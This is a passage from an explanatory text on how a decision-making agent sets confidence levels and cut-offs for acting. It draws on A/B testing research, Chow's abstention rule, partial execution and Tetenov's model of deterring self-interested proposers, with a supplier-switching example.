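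The default can also change during a task. In one of the tests by Liu and colleagues, a user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Seven of the models cancelled the flight before detecting that the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. Declining before the cancellation would have left the user with the old flight, but declining afterwards left the user with none. A gate that checked each call separately could approve the cancellation, since the user had asked for it, and then refuse the new booking. To avoid this, the agent has to evaluate the whole plan before the first step that it can't undo, including the chance that a later step will fail.

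## How should the confidence level and the cut-off be set?

The designer of an agent that follows the lower-bound rule has to choose a confidence level and a cut-off. The cut-off should reflect any downsides of acting that the utility measure leaves out, and the confidence level should reflect how tolerant the agent should be of error. A designer can easily treat the two as interchangeable because raising either makes the agent more cautious.

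### Costs belong in the cut-off

In the supplier example, the estimated saving of 2.0 dollars per order already excludes switching costs, so the right cut-off is zero. Suppose instead that the firm hasn't subtracted these costs, which are 0.50 per order. Its estimate is then 2.50 and its 90% lower bound is 0.58, which it should compare with a cut-off of 0.50. It switches with 0.08 to spare, as before. If it subtracts the costs from the estimate and also keeps the cut-off of 0.50, it counts them twice, so it compares 0.08 with 0.50 and stays with its current supplier.

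The cut-off must be in the same units as the utility. If utility is measured in dollars per order, a one-off set-up cost of $500 adds $0.50 to the cut-off if the firm expects to place 1,000 orders, and $5.00 if it expects to place 100.

Double counting is harder to notice when the second copy of the cost is in the confidence level. A manager who knows that switching is a nuisance might ask for a 95% bound instead of a 90% one. This raises the estimate the firm requires by 0.18 per order if the standard error is 0.5, by 0.54 if it is 1.5, and by 1.09 if it is 3. The nuisance doesn't depend on how much data the firm has, so a confidence level is a poor way to represent it.

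The opposite mistake is to use the cut-off as a general safety margin. If the firm switches whenever its estimate exceeds 0.50, a worthless supplier almost never passes when the standard error is 0.1, but passes 46% of the time when the standard error is 5.

An agent can also count the same reason for caution twice. If it shrinks its estimates towards a negative prior mean because most proposals are bad, it shouldn't demand a 95% bound for the same reason. If its utility measure already includes all the harm a failure would do, it shouldn't use that harm as a reason to raise the confidence level. A higher level is justified only if the agent thinks a loss from acting deserves more weight than a missed gain of the same size.

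### How much more must a loss count than a missed gain?

Suppose first that only the kind of error matters. The agent counts any false execution as K points and any refusal of a good action as 1 point, however much money is involved. The worst cases are then actions just below and just above zero utility, both of which pass with probability α. The expected penalty is K·α for the first and 1 − α for the second. These are equal when

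α = 1/(K + 1).

A 5% error level therefore implies that a false execution is 19 times as bad as a missed improvement, and a 1% level implies that it is 99 times as bad. Gelman found these preferences strange.

If the size of the error counts too, the agent can multiply its regret from harmful actions by K and choose the threshold with the smallest worst case. Tetenov solved this problem in his article on asymmetric regret. The worst regret on the harmful side falls as the threshold rises, and the worst regret on the beneficial side increases, so the best threshold makes K times the first equal to the second. The 95% rule's largest regrets were 0.0082s for harmful actions and 0.84s for beneficial ones, so it is optimal if

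K = 0.84/0.0082 ≈ 102.

Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, reports this figure and a weight of 970 for a 1% level. He adds that a weight of 3, which would be a more ordinary degree of loss aversion, gives a 34% level. The table includes two more levels, calculated the same way.

| Error level | z | Weight if only the kind of error counts | Weight if its size counts too |
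|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 34% | 0.41 | 2 | 3 |
| 20% | 0.84 | 4 | 10 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 9 | 34 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 19 | 102 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 99 | 970 |

The weights in the last column are so large because the harmful actions that pass a strict test would mostly do little harm. The test rarely passes an action that would lose a lot, but it often rejects actions that would gain a standard error or more. Missing so many gains is justified only if the agent gives small losses a very large weight.

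The firm in the supplier example would refuse to switch only if it weighted losses from switching about 40 times as heavily as equal missed savings. An agent that averages over a flat prior instead of looking at the worst case would have to weight losses about 80 times as heavily to justify the 95% rule. Tetenov concludes that loss aversion can't easily explain the conventional levels. Anyone who wants to defend them needs another reason, such as a pessimistic prior, an uncounted loss or the behaviour of the people who make the proposals.

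### Actions that succeed or fail

Some actions simply succeed or fail. Suppose a success gains 1 and a failure costs λ. With a success probability of p, acting earns p − (1 − p)λ on average, so the agent should act if

p ≥ λ/(1 + λ).

This is Chow's rule, from a 1970 article about when a classifier should decline to answer. The required probability is 50% if a failure loses as much as a success gains, 80% if it loses four times as much, and 90% if it loses nine times as much. It was 95% in the earlier refund example, where a wrong refund cost 19 times what a correct one gained.

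That 95% is a required probability of success, not a confidence level. Suppose the agent starts with a uniform prior over its success rate. After n successes and no failures, the probability that the next action succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which reaches 95% after 18 successes. A 95% lower confidence bound on the success rate reaches 95% only after 59. The agent may have a good reason to wait for 59, for example if it doesn't trust the uniform prior. But how bad a failure would be doesn't justify the extra wait, because the required probability already accounts for it.

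*Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (Song, Ward and colleagues, 2026) applies Chow's rule to language models that answer questions by searching a hospital database. A separate classifier uses the record of the model's steps to estimate the probability that its answer is correct. The system recalibrates this estimate on past cases because the rule is optimal only if the probabilities are accurate. It then withholds the answer if the estimate is below the threshold. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −λ, and declining to answer scores 0, or 1 if the database doesn't contain the answer.

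GPT-4o, now an old model, was the best of the five tested. With λ = 1, the system raised GPT-4o's average score from 0.08 to 0.24. Accuracy among the answers it gave rose from 54% to 69%, but it answered only 55% of questions, down from 84%. With λ = 9, the model scored −3.02 on its own. The system withheld almost every answer and scored 0.03, the same as refusing every question. At those stakes, the rule prevented a large loss, but the model wasn't accurate enough to be useful.

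Awarding a point for correctly refusing an unanswerable question raises the threshold. If the question is unanswerable with probability ε, the default of declining is worth ε on average instead of zero, so the required probability rises to (λ + ε)/(1 + λ), even though λ stays the same. For λ = 4 and ε = 0.10, it goes from 80% to 82%.

### Noise and base rates

An agent that sets its confidence level by weighted worst-case regret can keep that level fixed as its data improve, because both worst cases are proportional to the standard error, s. An agent with a prior should lower its confidence level as s falls, because its threshold in standard errors, as shown earlier, is −m·s/τ², where m is the prior mean and τ the prior standard deviation.

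*The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors* (Azevedo, Mao and colleagues, 2020) considers a firm with 1,000 business units that can test an innovation in some of them before adopting it everywhere. The firm expects such innovations to reduce revenue by 5% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so about 16% of them are improvements. The result from a single unit has a standard deviation of 30 points. For a test in n units, the formula gives a threshold of 6/√n standard errors. The best number of units depends on what testing costs. The table compares the best policy with a common convention of requiring significance at the 5% level and making the test large enough to detect a 2.5% gain with 80% probability. Costs and profits are percentages of revenue.

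| Cost of testing in all 1,000 units | Best number of units | Best threshold z | Matching confidence level | Profit, best policy | Profit, convention (890 units, z = 1.645) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 0.57 | 72% | 0.16 | −0.54 |
| 0.5 | 172 | 0.46 | 68% | 0.23 | −0.09 |
| 0.1 | 430 | 0.29 | 61% | 0.33 | 0.27 |

Most of the difference in profit comes from the size of the test rather than the threshold. Using the 95% rule instead of the best threshold reduces the gain, before testing costs, by only about 9% in a test of 890 units and by about 30% in a test of 110 units. A fixed 95% level reduces the gain only slightly when the data are precise, because few innovations have effects close enough to zero for the threshold to matter.

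The matching confidence level also rises as the share of good proposals falls. In the 110-unit test, if the average innovation reduced revenue by 1%, so that 42% were improvements, the matching level would be 55%. If it reduced revenue by 10%, so that about 2% were improvements, the level would be 87%. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) is a practical guide to learning from many past experiments.

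### Reversibility and the number of decisions

A mistake that is harder to undo lasts longer, and so carries more weight. Suppose a contract would commit the firm to 1,000 orders from the new supplier. If the firm refuses, it can reconsider after ten more orders, when it will know the true saving. A wrong switch then lasts 100 times as long as a wrong refusal, which gives it a weight close to the 102 that justifies a 95% bound.

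Now suppose the firm can cancel after 100 orders, when it will know the true saving, but the supplier won't repeat its offer if the firm refuses. A wrong refusal costs the firm the savings on 1,000 orders, while a wrong switch causes losses on only 100, so the weight on losses from switching is 0.1. By symmetry with the weight of 10 in the table, the firm should switch unless its estimate is more than about 0.85 standard errors *below* zero, which means accepting any estimate above −1.28. These calculations assume that the firm learns the true saving on schedule. A firm that might not notice a bad supplier, or might find it awkward to leave one, should use a higher weight.

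An agent doesn't need a higher confidence level just because it makes many decisions. In *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024) prove that if an agent with no prior wants to minimise its worst-case total regret over many independent proposals, it should still act on every proposal with a positive estimate. Gains and losses add up across proposals, so there is no extra penalty for making at least one mistake. The agent still has reason to use a stricter bound if false executions do damage that the utility estimate leaves out, or if someone has been promised that there will be no false executions.

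### Thresholds for launching product changes

Internet companies have unusually good data for setting the confidence level and cut-off because they run thousands of A/B tests, in which randomly chosen users see a changed version of a product and the rest see the current one. The convention is to launch a change only if it is significantly better at the 5% level. Several analyses of company data suggest that this is too strict for maximising the total gain.

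*A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing* (2017) uses past experiments at eBay to estimate an optimal p-value threshold of 0.46 for a single experiment, which is almost the estimate rule. If the company has tested the same change several times, the threshold applies to all the results combined, with more weight on the more precise ones.

Sudijono and colleagues studied experiments at Netflix, where the effects of proposed changes vary around an average close to zero. For a test with 5 million users, they also find an optimal threshold closer to 0.5 than to 0.05. In their simulations, the conventional rule loses up to nearly 80% of the achievable gain, depending on the number of ideas and users. A 95% lower bound would lose somewhat less, because the simulated rule requires an estimate at least 1.96 standard errors above zero, which corresponds to a 97.5% lower bound.

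They then ask what would make a 5% level optimal for one of the company's programmes. One possibility is a much more pessimistic prior than the one they estimated. Another is weighting losses about 60 times as heavily as gains. The third is an uncounted cost of launching each change, about nine times the average effect. They estimate that this cost is roughly a year's work by several engineers or data scientists, which is realistic for some changes but not for most routine ones. A company that does face such a cost should include it in the cut-off, where it will affect only the changes that are expensive to launch.

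Sudijono and colleagues change one of these factors at a time, and acknowledge that a combination could make a strict threshold optimal. In the supplier example, moderate reasons for caution add up quickly. With a prior mean of zero, a prior standard deviation of 2 and a standard error of 1.5, the firm would act on any positive estimate. The table shows what happens when it has one or more further reasons for caution.

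| Reason for caution | Estimate needed | Matching confidence level |
|---|---|---|
| Prior mean of −1 | 0.56 | 65% |
| Uncounted cost of 0.50 per order | 0.78 | 70% |
| Losses weighted three times as heavily | 0.82 | 71% |
| All of these | 2.16 | 93% |

With all of them, the firm should refuse the supplier, whose estimate is 2.0. A strict confidence level can therefore be reasonable, but the firm can set the level and the cut-off more clearly. If it includes the cost of 0.50 in the cut-off, the matching level is 87%. Keeping the level at 93% as well would count the cost twice.

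The rate at which the threshold should rise with noise also depends on how common extreme successes are. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) analyses about 1,500 experiments on Microsoft's Bing search engine, with nearly 20 million users each on average. The main measure was the share of searches in which users found what they wanted. The average idea slightly lowered this share, so launching every idea would have harmed the product. But the distribution of effects had very fat tails, so rare ideas with unusually large effects accounted for much of the possible gain.

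With a normal prior, the required number of standard errors grows in proportion to the standard error. With a fat-tailed prior, it grows extremely slowly as experiments get smaller, roughly like the square root of a logarithm. This is because an enormous estimate from a small experiment is almost certainly noise if effects are normally distributed, but may well be a real breakthrough if a few effects are enormous. Small experiments are much more useful when tails are fat. Azevedo and colleagues estimate that running 20% more experiments, each proportionally smaller, would have raised Bing's expected gains by 18.5%. These figures come from a preliminary version of the paper, and the researchers warn against applying them to newer products or other fields. The published version, *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (2020), keeps the central argument that the best strategy depends on whether most gains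 come from typical ideas or rare successes.

The main objection to a lenient threshold is that it lets through many changes that do nothing. Sudijono and colleagues reply that most of these false positives have small effects. A more serious concern is that a company may build later work on a discovery that isn't real. They suggest using two thresholds: a lenient one for launching a change, and a strict one for concluding that the idea behind it works and investing further in that idea. The concern remains unresolved because they know of little evidence on how much false positives harm later innovation.

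### Acting in part

With any threshold, a slight change in the evidence can reverse the agent's decision. If an action can succeed (+1) or fail (−1), and a trial yields 100 successes and 99 failures, the estimate rule applies the action to everyone. With 99 successes and 100 failures, it would apply the action to no one. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* proposes a rule that would apply the action to 54% of the population in the first case and 46% in the second.

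The rule minimises the worst-case average of squared regret. Suppose that θ is either +t or −t, and that given the data, the probability of +t is P. If the agent applies the action to a share d of cases, its regret is t(1 − d) when θ is +t and t·d when θ is −t. The expected squared regret is

P·t²(1 − d)² + (1 − P)·t²d²,

which is smallest when d = P. The agent should therefore act in the same proportion of cases as the probability that acting is right. With ordinary regret, the expression is linear in d, so the best choice is always all or nothing.

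For normal data, the worst case for the agent is an even chance of two such values, with t at about 1.23 standard errors. The best share is then

d = 1 / (1 + e^(−2.46·y/s)).

With an estimated saving of 2.0 and a standard error of 1.5, the firm would place 96% of its orders with the new supplier. It would place 69% there if the estimate were 0.50, half if it were zero and 31% if it were −0.50. Like the estimate rule, this rule doesn't favour the default.

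The paper's main example has a true benefit of 1 and a single observation with a standard error of 1. The two rules then compare as follows.

| | Estimate rule | Partial execution |
|---|---|---|
| Average regret | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Standard deviation of regret | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Average squared regret | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Chance of missing more than 95% of the benefit | 16% | 1.4% |

Partial execution makes a very bad result much less likely, but the agent gives up about 30% more on average. That may be worthwhile for a government choosing a policy once for a whole population. It is less so for a firm that makes hundreds of independent decisions, because good and bad luck will largely cancel out.

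The action must also be divisible. A firm can split its orders between suppliers, but it can't install 96% of a new accounting system. Tossing a weighted coin doesn't solve the problem, because the firm would end up with either all of the regret or none of it. Where splitting is possible, it also protects against the hot stove effect, because the firm keeps receiving data on both suppliers. For the same reason, matching the share to the probability is a standard method of exploration when choices are repeated, called Thompson sampling.

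### Proposals from people who gain by approval

The rule can also affect the quality of the proposals, an effect left out so far. A supplier knows more about its own reliability than the firm does, and it profits from the contract even if the firm loses. If bad suppliers have a good chance of passing, more of them will apply. Tetenov uses this to give a different justification for strict tests, with drug approval as a main example.

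In his model, the agent first announces its rule. The proposer, who knows the true θ, then decides whether to pay for a trial at cost c. If the agent approves the proposal, the proposer gains b. A proposer who cares about expected profit runs the trial only if the probability of approval is at least c/b. The agent can therefore deter every harmful proposal by setting

α = c/b.

Suppose a trial costs a supplier $5,000 and the contract is worth $100,000 to it. The error level is then $5,000/$100,000, or 5%. A supplier with θ = 0 would pass 5% of the time, so it would break even on average. A harmful supplier, with θ one standard error below zero, would pass 0.4% of the time and lose about $4,600 on average. A good supplier, with θ one standard error above zero, would pass 26% of the time and make about $21,000 on average.

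Under the estimate rule, the same harmful supplier would apply because it would pass 16% of the time and make an average profit of about $11,000. So would any supplier whose true saving is less than 1.64 standard errors below zero. A 1% level, however, would also deter suppliers that would save the firm up to 0.68 standard errors per order, because they would pass less than 5% of the time.

This explains features of the 5% rule that are otherwise hard to defend. The level limits only the probability of a false execution because the proposer decides whether to apply based on that probability. The level also doesn't depend on how much harm a bad proposal would do, since proposers with bad proposals never apply. And a maximin agent, which would never act on a fixed set of proposals, can accept good ones when proposers choose whether to apply, and still guarantee itself a utility of at least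 zero.

The level also works when a supplier can repeat the trial, as long as it pays the full cost each time. A supplier with θ = 0 that kept running new trials until one succeeded would need 20 on average, at a total cost of $100,000, which is what the contract is worth. But if the supplier could check its results every day and submit them as soon as they looked favourable, the agent would also need an anytime-valid bound.

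The model doesn't support 5% as a general standard. If the contract were worth $1 million to the supplier, the level would be 0.5%, and if it were worth $10,000, the level would be 50%, which is the estimate rule. The agent needs to know the contract's value and the trial's cost, and be sure that the proposer paid for the trial and reported it honestly.

An agent that can put a prior on the quality of potential proposers should set α above c/b. Suppose the firm in the example raises α from 5% to 10%. Slightly harmful suppliers, up to 0.36 standard errors below zero, now find it worthwhile to apply, but the firm loses at most 0.018 standard errors on average from each. A good supplier one standard error above zero now passes 39% of the time instead of 26%, so the firm gains an average of 0.13 standard errors from each. The firm therefore benefits from the change unless there are at least seven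 of these bad suppliers for every such good one. Tetenov proves that the best α for an agent with a prior approaches c/b as the share of bad potential proposers approaches 100%, so setting α at c/b suits fields where anyone can produce endless worthless proposals.

Deterrence can also fail if proposers are unsure how good their innovations are and would gain disproportionately from a good one. In one of Tetenov's examples, approval is worth 0 to the proposer if the innovation is harmful (θ = −1), 1 if it has no effect and 10 if it is good (θ = 1). A trial costs 0.5 and has a standard error of 1, so the formula gives a 50% level. A proposer who thinks the innovation has a 10% chance of being good and a 90% chance of being harmful expects to make 0.34 by applying, while the agent expects to lose 0.06. The proposer applies anyway, because it gains a lot if the innovation is good and doesn't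 bear the harm if it is not. Tetenov shows that this can't happen when the data are normal and the proposer's gain increases with quality at a constant or decreasing rate.

Finally, the agent may be able to screen proposers without using statistics. Suppose a worthless product would earn its maker 100 if approved and a good one would earn more. The agent could approve anyone who spends 100 on the application, whatever the trial shows. Only makers of good products would then apply, and all of them would get approval. This works only if proposers know the quality of what they offer and can afford the fee. A small firm with a good product and little money could not apply, whereas a trial would give it at least a chance to show that its product is good.
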